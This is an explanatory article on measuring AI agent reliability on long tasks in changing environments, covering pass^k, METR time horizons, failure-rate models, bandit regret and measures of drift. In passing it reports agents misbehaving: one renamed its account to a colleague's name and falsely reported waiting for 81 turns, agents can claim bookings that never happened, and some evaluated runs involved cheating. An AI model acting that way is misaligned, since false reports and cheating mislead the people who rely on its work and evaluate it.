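# How to measure the reliability of AI agents on long tasks when the environment changes

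## Agents, long tasks and changing environments

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as searching a website, running a program or sending an email, and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Businesses now leave agents to work alone for hours. In that time, a supplier may raise a price, a website may move its checkout page, or a colleague may edit a file that the agent read at the start. An agent is reliable under these conditions if it keeps finishing the job properly even when something it learned earlier is no longer true. Measuring this reliability requires a test in which the environment changes while the agent is working, but most tests of agents keep the environment fixed.

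### Agents, runs and scores

An agent's environment is the external system it directly interacts with, according to *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which treats the environment as the most basic difference between an agent and a chatbot. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI model behind both.) A chatbot only talks to people, while a coding agent works with a code repository, a terminal and a set of automated tests, and when a test fails it can read the error and try again.

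To do this, the model needs software, called the harness, that passes it instructions, carries out its tool calls and stores its notes. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, treats "agent" and "harness" as separate terms. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that anyone who tests an agent is testing the model and the harness together. The second view is safer for measurement, because *The Horizon Gap* also reports that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness, so a score reflects both.

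A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a "trial", and researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of learning from rewards, call it an "episode". A grader, which may be a program, a person or another language model, decides whether the run succeeded. The grader should check what happened in the environment as well as the agent's account, because an agent can report that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

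Language models generate text partly at random, so the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Testers therefore repeat each task. The simplest score, pass@1, is the chance of success on one attempt. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests customer service agents in a simulated shop and a simulated airline, added a stricter score for work that has to go right every time. This score, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which rises with k while pass^k falls.

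The estimate of pass^k for one task is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If c of n runs succeed, that share is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For example, if 6 of 8 runs succeed, 20 of the 56 possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 36%. Cubing the observed success rate of 75% would give 42%. That would be correct if the true success rate were known to be 75%, but cubing a rate observed over only eight runs overestimates pass^3 on average.

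The first results show why averaging over tasks matters. In June 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o, since overtaken by newer models, scored about 61% on the shop tasks at pass@1 and about 25% at pass^8. If it had had the same 61% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only 2% of the time. GPT-4o must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and failed others often. Conditions were constant, because each repeat of a task started from the same instructions to the simulated customer and the same database rules.

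### What makes a task long

Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of decisions or actions between its start and completion. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the fewest actions an ideal agent would need, because an agent that takes 50 actions by repeatedly failing at one simple sub-task is not doing a long task. By this measure, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions, however many a real agent takes.

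That removes the agent's clumsiness from the count, but it still treats all steps alike. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company where the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Of the run's 98 actions over 22 minutes, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent, and those two decided the result.

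Their own definition drops the step count. A task is long when its outcome depends materially on keeping state, maintaining dependencies or recovering from trouble over repeated interactions. A thousand unrelated dictionary look-ups would make a short task a thousand times over, since a mistake in one does nothing to the rest. Migrating a database is long even if it takes forty commands, because the thirtieth relies on what the fifth one found. (Another measure, the time horizon, rates tasks by how long they take a person.)

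This definition suits the study of changing environments better than a count does, because a later change can make the information an agent carries forward from early steps false. The minimum count is also no longer fixed for a given task when the environment can change. If the shop redesigns its checkout halfway through the purchase, even an ideal agent may need more than eight actions.

Task length is distinct from context length and memory. Chen and colleagues separate the amount of text a model can take in at once, which is a property of the model, from the persistence of information across steps, which depends on the whole system. A harness can help a model with a short context work through a long task by summarising as it goes. If the environment changes, however, a summary written before the change may keep giving the model outdated facts.

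### Stationary environments and drift

An environment is stationary if its rules do not change over time, so the same action in the same state has the same probability of each result at step 900 as at step 10. A stationary environment can still be random. Rolling a die, for example, is stationary unless someone swaps the die for a loaded one. The environment's state can also change. When an agent cancels an order, the order's status changes, but the rules for cancelling stay the same.

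Let s be the current state, a the agent's action, s′ the next state, and r the reward, a number for how good the result was. The rules of the environment are the probabilities p(s′, r | s, a). Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, call a process stationary when these probabilities stay the same over time. Otherwise, they add a time index and write p_t(s′, r | s, a). *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2019) states the condition separately for the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state, and the reward function. Neither may vary with time in a stationary environment, and either can change alone. For example, a website that rearranges its menus changes the transition function, because a click now leads somewhere else. A manager who decides mid-project that speed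 matters more than cost changes the rewards but not where clicks lead.

If the rules stay fixed and the task has no deadline, an agent that has found the best action for each state can keep using it. Near a deadline, the best action can change even under fixed rules. If the rules change over time, so can the best action in a given state, so Chen and Allen define a policy as a series of sub-policies, one for each time step. In a small grid world with changing rules, their time-aware versions of Q-learning found the best routes, but standard Q-learning, which learns one value for each action in each state, did not.

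A changing environment can be described by fixed rules if the state includes the time. For example, "the price doubles at noon" is then a fixed rule. This helps a planner that knows about the noon change, but not an agent that has never observed the environment after noon. Tests therefore need to account for what the agent could know when it acted.

Drift is any change in the environment that the agent did not cause, whether sudden or gradual. A sudden change takes effect at a change point. It is announced if the agent is told about it and silent if the agent has to infer it. Wang, Bai and colleagues give an example from database work in which someone renames columns while an agent is writing queries. The agent keeps using the layout it saw earlier and gets either an error or a wrong answer that looks fine. The error is the better outcome because it gives the agent something to react to.

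*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents cope with changes they are not told about. The agent sees cases from a field such as finance or healthcare, each a set of numbers, and picks one of four actions. A hidden rule determines which action is best, and the agent can try out invented cases to learn it. Partway through, without notice, one factor in the rule is replaced by a new one and another reverses its effect. In October 2026, Wang, Lai and colleagues tested eight models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-12B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GPT-6-Luna, GPT-6-Sol and Gemini-3.8-Flash. On a scale where random choice earns 0 and perfect choice 100, the best model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, scored 67. Removing only the silent change raised the average score by 6.2 points.

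### Four kinds of change

An agent's score can drop for several reasons. The subject here is a change in the environment during the run, which can be mistaken for three other kinds of change.

Benchmark designers correct and replace tasks between versions, so two scores under the same benchmark name may come from different tests. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts a successor of τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, takes its telecom tasks from the original release because the latest one had not updated them, which implies that other tasks had changed. Changing a task between versions, even deliberately, tests something different from changing it during a run. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey of agents that adapt without retraining, argue that if the rules change only between runs, and each run opens with a clean description of the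 current rules, the test mainly shows whether the agent can follow a description. They consider it harder when evidence from before and after the change is in the same context and the agent has to work out which part still holds.

The agent itself may have changed. Companies update the models they serve, often without telling users, as earlier studies collected in *Silent Updates* (2026) found. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a database function that passed all its tests with Anthropic's Sonnet 4 but failed one, for safe encoding, the next day. The paper suggests that the provider silently changed its infrastructure, but a single failure in a small manual check could also be ordinary variation between runs. An agent can also go off course within a run, for instance by losing track of its goal, and some researchers call this drift too. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation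 in LLM Agents* (2026) treats this kind of drift and a changing environment as separate pressures, with controls that let experimenters vary them systematically.

A score may also change because the grader changed, which is a serious risk when the grader is itself a language model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that when Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 as the judge of a fixed set of proposals, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% dropped out of it, and the new judge gave 93% of all proposals the same score. A judge can also change without a new model. *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of how to tell a change in the system from a change in the judge, produced a harsher judge by giving the same model a stricter prompt.

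A fixed grader can stop agreeing with human evaluators because the cases it grades have changed, which *PromptOps* (2026) calls "judge drift". This is a concern for any test that changes the environment mid-run. The grader and the agent face new situations at the same time, so a drop in the score could come from either.

The practical approach is to fix and record the task version, model version, harness and grader, and let only the environment vary. Commercial services don't always let users fix the model version, and the model could be updated during a run that lasts many hours.

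### Bandits, regret and a purchasing agent

The simplest mathematical model of this situation is the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A player faces several machines, plays one per round, and sees only what that one pays. Each round, the player can choose the machine that has paid best so far or try another, which may pay less now but could turn out to be better. Regret is how much less reward the player earns than a stated reference policy would have earned. If the machines never change, the usual reference policy is to play the best one every round.

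Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, studied slot machines whose payouts jump at unknown moments. They measured regret against a player who is on the best machine at every moment (dynamic regret). They proved that no policy can keep its regret over T rounds below the order of √T both when payouts stay fixed and when they change, although regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T when they stay fixed. A player who rarely tries the inferior machines loses little while payouts stay fixed, but may go a long time without discovering that one of those machines has become the best.

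An invented example of a purchasing agent illustrates the same point with easier arithmetic. The agent places 1,000 orders, one at a time, and chooses among five suppliers, A to E, for each. It currently buys from A, which yields 0.5 units of value to the company per order. The other four yield 0, and the agent has this in its records at the start. After order 400, D begins to yield 1, but the agent isn't notified. Nothing else changes, yields are not random, and the agent sees the yield only of the orders it places.

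An agent that stays with A throughout collects 1,000 × 0.5 = 500. One that switched to D exactly at the change point would collect 400 × 0.5 + 600 × 1 = 800. The regret of staying is therefore 300, all of it from after the change point. Orders with A still yield 0.5 after the change, so the agent can't detect the change from those orders and has to place one with D to find out. Before the change, each order placed away from A gives up 0.5, so checking all four alternatives once gives up 2.

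## What a test with a fixed environment misses

The best-known measure of how long a task an AI agent can handle comes from tests with a fixed environment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives agents tasks that skilled people have also done, and works out how long a task can get before the agent fails half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this measure and lists as one limitation that the environment in METR's tasks mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it. In real tasks, the environment often does change.

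If drift hurts all agents about equally, a fixed test overstates how long they can work but still ranks them correctly. If drift hurts some agents much more than others, the ranking can be wrong too.

### METR's time horizon

An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, Kwa and colleagues timed professionals on software and research tasks lasting from about a second to 30 hours. A task's length t is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its results:

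p(success) = σ(β × (log H − log t))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the horizon. When t equals H, the expression in brackets is zero, so the chance of success is 50%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a time horizon doesn't measure how long the agent takes. A ten-hour horizon refers to work that takes a person ten hours, which the agent may finish in one.

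In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Both figures are out of date. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the news site The Information, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

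Horizons this long are hard to measure precisely. In METR's previous suite, only 5 of 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on whether runs in which the model cheated counted as failures or successes. The trend is more robust than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats the human completion times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The November update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, but a longer task can still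 have a fixed environment.

Kwa and colleagues did check whether more realistic tasks would change their results. They rated the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as scarce resources or unclear scoring. One factor, "dynamic environment", applies when the environment changes on its own in ways that affect success. For tasks of the same length, each extra factor lowered success by roughly 8.1%. But agents improved just as fast on the messier tasks as on the less messy ones. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025.

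That is decent evidence that progress is not confined to tidy tasks, but weak evidence about drift. The messiness score adds up 16 features, so an agent could do badly in changing environments and still do well on tasks that are messy in other ways. The average task had only 3.2 of these features, and few tasks can have had the one for changing environments, since most of the environments were static. Tasks under an hour also leave little time for the environment to change.

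Testers also can't safely guess how a complication will affect an agent. Kwa and colleagues took a task that requires finding a fact in a collection of documents, scrambled the file and folder names, and made the question vaguer. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but OpenAI's o1 succeeded in 50% of runs instead of 34%. The original question included the phrase "AR report". o1 often searched for that phrase, found nothing because the document used a slightly different name, and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more widely and found the report more often.

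### A constant rate of failure

To work out what drift does to a time horizon, it helps to have a model of how agents fail without it. The simplest comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, which applies survival analysis to METR's data. The hazard rate h is the chance of failing in the next unit of time, given no failure so far. If it is constant, the chance of completing a task of length t is

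p(success) = e^(−ht)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, ln 2 / h. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks completes a quarter of all two-day tasks. Under this model, the horizon also shrinks when the job requires more reliability. An agent with a half-life of 40 hours would succeed 80% of the time on 13-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 35 minutes.

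The model holds exactly if a task is a chain of subtasks, the agent has to get every one of them right, and the chance of failure per minute of human work stays the same whatever has happened before. These conditions rule out going back to repair an early mistake.

Ord finds that this curve fits METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one free parameter instead of two. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kwa and colleagues measured 0.25, which Ord considers within the margin of error. People seem to do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would imply. Their success rate was about 50% at 1.5 hours and still above 20% at 12 hours. Perhaps people are better at fixing their mistakes, or, as Ord points out, the difference could come from averaging over people of different ability.

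The same kind of averaging can affect results for agents. In an invented example, an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. It succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks. Extrapolating from the one-hour result at a constant failure rate would predict 8% at eight hours, so a reader might conclude that the agent gets more reliable as it works, even though its failure rate is constant within each half of the tasks.

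*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tests this more directly by counting steps. It ran nine older models (Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and Claude-3-Haiku) on four kinds of synthetic task at several lengths. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, a constant failure rate per step fit the results better than a straight-line decline or a sudden drop.

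Some results fit a constant failure rate less well. In one task, the agent follows a hidden chain, inspecting one item to learn which to inspect next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with 8 links. At a constant failure rate, it would have succeeded in 0.87², or 76%, of runs with 16 links, but it succeeded in 13%. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 7% with 4 links to 33% with 16, which a constant failure rate can't produce.

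Mittal also found that the average accuracy of single steps fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and takes this as a sign that the hazard rises. It doesn't have to be. In the same experiments, agents rarely recovered from a first error. Accuracy would then fall over the run even if the chance of a first error never changed, because more and more runs would already have gone wrong. (Mittal's projections to the lengths of well-known benchmarks are best ignored, because they do not follow from the paper's own formula. A reliability of 0.61 per step leaves about a 2% chance of success after eight steps, far below the projected value.)

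The failure rate also depends on the kind of work. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open models in early 2026 on tasks that take humans from under 5 minutes to over 2 hours. Their score, which gives partial credit for completed subtasks, fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. This suggests that an agent needs a separate half-life for each kind of work, although a partial-credit score can't be used to test whether the hazard is constant. With that restriction, Ord's model is a reasonable baseline but not an established law.

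### Adding drift to the failure rate

Now let the environment change. Suppose changes arrive at random at an average rate of v per hour, regardless of what the agent does, and each has a probability f of making the run fail. Fatal changes then arrive at rate vf, and the chance of getting through t hours without one is e^(−vft). If ordinary failures and fatal changes are independent, the chance of avoiding both is

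e^(−ht) × e^(−vft) = e^(−(h + vf)t)

So the hazard rises from h to h + vf. In an invented example, an agent with a half-life of 16 hours has h = 0.043 per hour. If a change arrives every ten hours on average (v = 0.1) and 40% of changes are fatal (f = 0.4), drift adds 0.04 per hour, and the half-life falls to about 8.3 hours.

Drift of this kind multiplies the agent's success rate in a fixed environment by the second factor, e^(−vft), whether or not that rate follows Ord's model. This lowers the success rate from 50% to 26% on a 16-hour task, but only from 96% to 92% on a one-hour task. A test with short tasks will therefore barely show the effect of changes, even if it includes them.

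Drift also limits the half-life. With these numbers, an agent that never failed in a fixed environment would still have a half-life of ln 2 / 0.04, or 17.3 hours. A half-life of 40 hours in a fixed environment would drop to 12.1 hours, and drift would cause 70% of the agent's failures, compared with 48% for the 16-hour agent. As agents get better at fixed tasks, drift causes a larger share of their remaining failures, and fixed tasks don't test for it. METR's horizons could therefore rise steadily while agents improve much more slowly at work.

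The calculations so far assume that the agent works at human speed. METR's horizons are measured in human working time, but how often suppliers and software vendors make changes doesn't depend on how fast the agent works. An agent ten times as fast as a person does 16 hours' worth of work in 1.6 hours and encounters a tenth as many changes. Drift then adds 0.004 to the failure rate per hour of human work instead of 0.04. The half-life is about 14.6 hours, not far below the original 16, and the ceiling rises to 173 hours.

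Speed protects an agent against drift because fewer changes happen before it finishes, and METR's measure doesn't account for this. But speed only helps while the agent is working. If the agent has to wait two days for a manager's approval, it is exposed to two days of changes, just as a person would be. Speed doesn't help at all with jobs that last a fixed time, such as handling a company's orders for a month.

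The formula is crude in other ways. Changes often come in clusters, for instance at the start of a financial year. The fatal share f probably isn't constant either, because late in a run the agent relies on more facts that it gathered earlier, and a change can invalidate more of them. But some changes make a task easier.

Even so, the formula separates two quantities that a test with a fixed environment leaves out. The rate v depends mostly on the workplace, while the fatal share f depends on the agent, its harness and the task, and can differ between agents that get similar results in a fixed test. Suppose a second agent, working at human speed, has a half-life of 12 hours, but 10% of changes are fatal to it. At the same rate of change, its half-life falls to 10.2 hours, which is still longer than the first agent's, which falls from 16 hours to 8.3.

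### How a change can reverse a ranking

In that example the second agent happens to cope better with changes. There is also a reason to expect such reversals, because some habits that protect an agent from drift lower its score when nothing changes. The previous section's invented purchasing example shows this, with supplier D overtaking supplier A without notice after order 400.

An agent that always buys from A collects 500 whether or not D improves. The best possible total is 500 if D does not improve and 800 if it does.

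A second agent also buys from A, but each order has a 6.3% chance of going instead to one of the other four suppliers, picked at random. If the agent finds one that yields 1, it buys there from then on. Without a change, it wastes about 63 orders and collects about 468. With the change, each order has a 1.6% chance of going to D, so the agent finds D after about 63 orders on average and collects about 755.

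The table gives the expected totals for several rates of trying other suppliers.

| Orders spent on trying others | Nothing changes | D improves after order 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 500 |
| 2% | 490 | 700 |
| 6.3% | 468 | 755 |
| 20% | 400 | 749 |

The agent that never checks elsewhere ranks first in a fixed environment but last, by a wide margin, when the environment changes. A fixed test therefore penalizes checking, and a developer who tunes an agent to score well on such tests will tend to remove the habit.

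Which agent is better in practice depends on how likely a change is and when it happens. Trying others on 6.3% of orders loses 32 if nothing changes and gains 255 if D improves after order 400, so it is better on average if the chance of such a change is above about 11%. If D improved only after about order 890, the agent that stays with A would do better, because too few orders would remain to make up for the losses from earlier trials.

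### Proofs that the trade-off is unavoidable

Garivier and Moulines proved that, in the bandit problem, no policy can lose almost nothing in a fixed environment and still react quickly to changes. Let R be any policy's expected regret over T rounds when payouts stay fixed. Then, outside some extreme cases, there is a version of the same game in which one inferior machine temporarily becomes the best and the policy's regret is at least C × T/R. The constant C depends on the payouts but not on T.

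If a policy's regret grows only as log T when payouts stay fixed, then by the bound, its regret in the worst changing game grows at least as fast as T/log T, which is almost as bad as losing a fixed amount every round.

Garivier and Moulines also simulated a standard policy of this kind, UCB-1, which plays the machine with the highest plausible payout given the results so far. The simulation ran for 10,000 rounds with three machines, and the third machine was the best only from round 3,000 to round 5,000. UCB-1 adapted quickly to the first change because it had played the third machine too little to rule it out. After the second change, it took a very long time to go back to the first machine, because it had so many good results from the third that new bad ones barely moved the average. Two variants that discounted or dropped old results adapted to the changes much sooner.

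*Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, October 2026) derives the trade-off, up to constant factors, for a family of problems that includes the purchasing example. The rewards in these problems are not random. The agent knows at the start what every option yields. It also knows that at most one alternative will improve, and by how much if it does, but not whether one will improve, which one, or when.

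Let n be the number of alternatives and g the amount by which they fall short of the current choice. The improved alternative beats the current choice by the same amount g. If the agent may lose at most r in a fixed environment, the smallest worst-case regret it can guarantee when there is a change is of the order

min{ gT, g√(nT) + g²nT / (r + gn) }

The last term comes from the delay in detecting a change. Each trial of an alternative loses g while nothing has changed, so a total loss of r allows r/g trials, and at least one of the n alternatives gets at most k = r/(gn) of them. Those k trials divide the T rounds into k + 1 gaps, and a change within a gap stays hidden until the gap ends. If the change comes at a random moment, the average wait is at least about T/(2(k + 1)) rounds, and each round of waiting loses at least g. Multiplying the wait by the loss per round gives the last term,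 apart from a factor of 2.

A larger budget shortens the wait, but no budget removes the floor set by the middle term, g√(nT). In the purchasing example, g = 0.5, n = 4 and T = 1,000, so the floor is on the order of 32. Zhang also gives a simple rule that achieves the trade-off, which is to try a random alternative at a fixed rate of at most √(n/T). Here that is √(4/1,000), the 6.3% in the table. At this rate, the number of orders used for trials over the whole run equals the average number needed to find the improved supplier.

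These theorems apply only loosely to AI agents. They concern the worst case, in which the change comes where and when the agent is least prepared, and they assume the agent can learn about a supplier only by placing an order. A real purchasing agent can read a price list or send an email, which costs far less than a bad order. A change in one option may also reveal changes in others. Zhang notes that an existing bandit algorithm keeps its regret logarithmic in a fixed environment and still handles changes that show up across all the options at once. If a fall in steel prices makes every supplier cheaper, the agent will see a lower price on its usual invoice and have a good reason to check the other suppliers.

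Language models also contain information about the world that a bandit algorithm lacks, such as that many suppliers revise their prices in January. This helps if the agent can use it to decide when or where to check. Information that something might change is not enough, since Zhang's agent has that too. An agent that wrongly assumes its contract fixes all prices for a year may check less than one that makes no assumption. The theorems also describe how regret grows with T, but their constants are unknown or loose, so they can't predict a particular agent's score over 1,000 orders.

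A test with a fixed environment can't show whether an agent checks for changes. Suppose a third purchasing agent reads a free and accurate price list before every order. It collects 500 if nothing changes and 800 if D improves. The agent that never checks collects 500 either way, so the two get the same score in a fixed environment.

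## Choosing what changes and how fast

A tester has to change something during the run to distinguish a purchasing agent that checks the price list from one that never does. The tester must decide what changes, by how much, how often and when. These decisions matter as much as the choice of task, because two tests with nominally the same amount of change can differ greatly in difficulty.

### Real and virtual drift

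Researchers who study data streams, such as sensor readings or news feeds, call changes of this kind concept drift. Let X be the input a system receives and y the right response to it. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) calls drift real if p(y | X) changes, so that the same input now needs a different response. It calls drift virtual if only p(X) changes, so that the mix of inputs is different but each input still needs the same response as before.

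Their example is a program that picks property news for someone looking for a home. If the news site gets a new editor, the writing style changes, but the reader still wants articles about houses. If the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, the same articles become irrelevant, which is real drift. For the purchasing agent, D's improvement is real drift because the same order should now go to a different supplier. A seasonal rush of orders for printer paper is virtual drift if the best supplier for each product stays the same.

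Another survey, *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), expresses the distinction in terms of time. Drift is real if the right answer still depends on the time once the input is known. Whether a change is real drift therefore depends on what the agent sees. If every order arrives with the current price list, a price rise changes the input, and the rule "buy from the cheapest" still works. If the agent read the list once at the start, the same price rise is real drift, because an identical order now needs a different supplier. A tester can therefore make the same change much harder to handle by no longer showing the agent the current facts.

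A test should also include virtual drift. It can lower a score if the agent handles the new inputs badly. It can also set off false alarms and lead to unnecessary adaptation that wastes resources, as *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (2022) warns.

### Sudden, incremental, gradual and recurring drift

The surveys also distinguish types of drift by how they unfold. Sudden drift occurs at a change point. Incremental drift passes through many intermediate states, as when an exchange rate falls slightly every hour. In gradual drift, the old and new states alternate, and the new one becomes more frequent. For example, a company might show a redesigned page on 10% of visits, then on half, then on all of them. In recurring drift, an earlier state returns, as when a courier charges more every weekend.

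When a change is sudden, the tester can measure detection delay and recovery time from the moment it happens. Incremental drift has no such moment, so the natural substitute is the point at which the best action changes. In gradual drift, old and new conditions alternate, so an agent that sees the new page once and then the old one again may reasonably take the new page for a glitch. Recurring drift favours agents that keep their old notes, but only if the run lasts long enough for the old conditions to return.

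Gama and colleagues point out that many adaptive methods assume sudden changes that never reverse, although real data streams often mix several patterns. Sudden changes are still the best starting point because their results are the easiest to interpret. Evaluators can then test the other patterns as separate conditions.

An agent shouldn't adapt to a one-off anomaly as if it were drift. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) controls the two with separate settings. One is the probability that a valid tool call fails with a timeout message. The other, the drift fraction, is the share of active tools whose names the benchmark reassigns between tasks. An agent that abandons a tool after a single timeout has mistaken noise for drift, and a test without random failures can't detect this error.

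### Three ways to state the amount of change

The simplest measure is the number of change points. It is easy to report, but a one-cent price rise counts the same as a supplier going out of business.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, measure size instead. Let μ_t(k) be the average yield of option k in round t, on a scale from 0 to 1. The total variation over T rounds is

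V = Σ max_k |μ_{t+1}(k) − μ_t(k)|, summed over t = 1, …, T − 1

The formula adds up the largest change in any option's yield at each step. The variation budget is an upper limit on this total, V. An environment can use up its budget in a few jumps or in a thousand small changes. Besbes and colleagues illustrate this with two schedules, each with a budget of 3. One spreads the variation over the whole game, and the other uses it all in the first third.

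The budget does not record whether the changes affect the best choice. Suk and Kpotufe (2021), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, point out that V can be large even when the same option stays best throughout. Even a switch of the best option may be too brief or too small to matter. They count only significant shifts, which occur when no option is safe any more. With K options, option a stops being safe once its losses against the best option, over some stretch from round s to round e, satisfy

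Σ (μ_t* − μ_t(a)) ≥ √(K × (e − s)), summed over t = s, …, e

where μ_t* is the yield of the best option in round t. A significant shift happens as soon as every option has crossed this line at some time since the last shift. The square root is there because a player who has to learn the yields from noisy results may lose about that much even in a fixed environment. Smaller losses are hard to tell from the ordinary cost of learning.

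In the purchasing example, A loses 0.5 per order once D has improved. After 19 orders the total loss is 9.5, just above the threshold of √(5 × 18) = 9.49, so A is no longer safe. The other four suppliers, including D, had already exceeded the threshold in the first 19 orders of the run, because they yielded 0 while A yielded 0.5. All five have now exceeded it, so the shift counts from order 419.

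The table shows all three measures for four invented schedules. Each schedule covers 1,000 orders, starts from the same yields and has a variation of exactly 1.

| Schedule | Change points | Variation | Significant shifts | Loss from staying with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D jumps to 1 after order 400 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 300 |
| D rises to 1 in equal steps over the whole run | 999 | 1 | 1 | 125 |
| D jumps to 1 after order 985 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7.5 |
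| A rises to 1 after order 400 and returns to 0.5 after order 700 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that never checks anything gets a perfect score on the last schedule but loses 300 on the first. If a benchmark reported only its variation budget, the two schedules would look equally demanding.

*Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) describes a different pattern as the hardest use of a given budget when rewards are noisy. One option is slightly better than the rest, and a different option becomes the best every K^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3) rounds. With five suppliers, 1,000 orders and a budget of 1, the best supplier changes every 171 orders, and its average reward is only 0.17 higher than the others'. If each order simply succeeds or fails, the agent has barely enough orders to find the best supplier before another replaces it. A bigger lead would be easier to spot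 and the budget would allow fewer changes, while missing a smaller one would do little harm. Besbes and colleagues proved that no policy can keep its worst-case regret below the order of (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), which is higher than the √T that is possible when nothing changes.

For a test with a few sudden changes to software or rules, the number of change points is enough if the tester also lists the changes. The variation budget suits prices, delivery times and other quantities that change gradually. It is awkward for tool interfaces, because renaming a field is a change with no natural size. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), which tests web agents, handles this with two budgets, one for rewards and one for the probabilities of what each action leads to. It combines them after multiplying the second by the number of steps in an episode, since a changed step can affect everything after it. However,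 it lets the environment change only between episodes.

Significant shifts are most useful for checking a schedule before any agent runs. To identify them, the tester has to know what every option would have yielded at every moment, which is possible in a simulator but rarely on a live website. The exact threshold matters less than having one. For a purchasing agent, "continuing as before would lose the company at least 10 units" would work as well as the square root. Suk and Kpotufe also built an algorithm whose regret depends on the number of significant shifts, up to logarithmic factors, without being notified of them. An agent can therefore reasonably ignore all other changes, and a test shouldn't penalize it for doing so.

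### Setting the rate from records

Many things an agent relies on have a dated history. Suppliers keep old price lists, software vendors publish changelogs, and code repositories store every edit. A tester can list the facts a task depends on, count how many times each has changed in a way that would alter the right action, and divide by the length of the record. This gives the rate v in the failure formula from the previous section.

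The largest study of such records for agent tools is *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which examined servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to outside tools. In weekly checks of 1,869 remote servers over three months, the share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. The study also collected 9,273 past versions of 515 servers. Of the tools in the earliest versions, 32.5% had been modified by the latest version and 22.1% had disappeared. The most common changes were edited tool descriptions and new tools, followed by edited parameter descriptions and new optional parameters.

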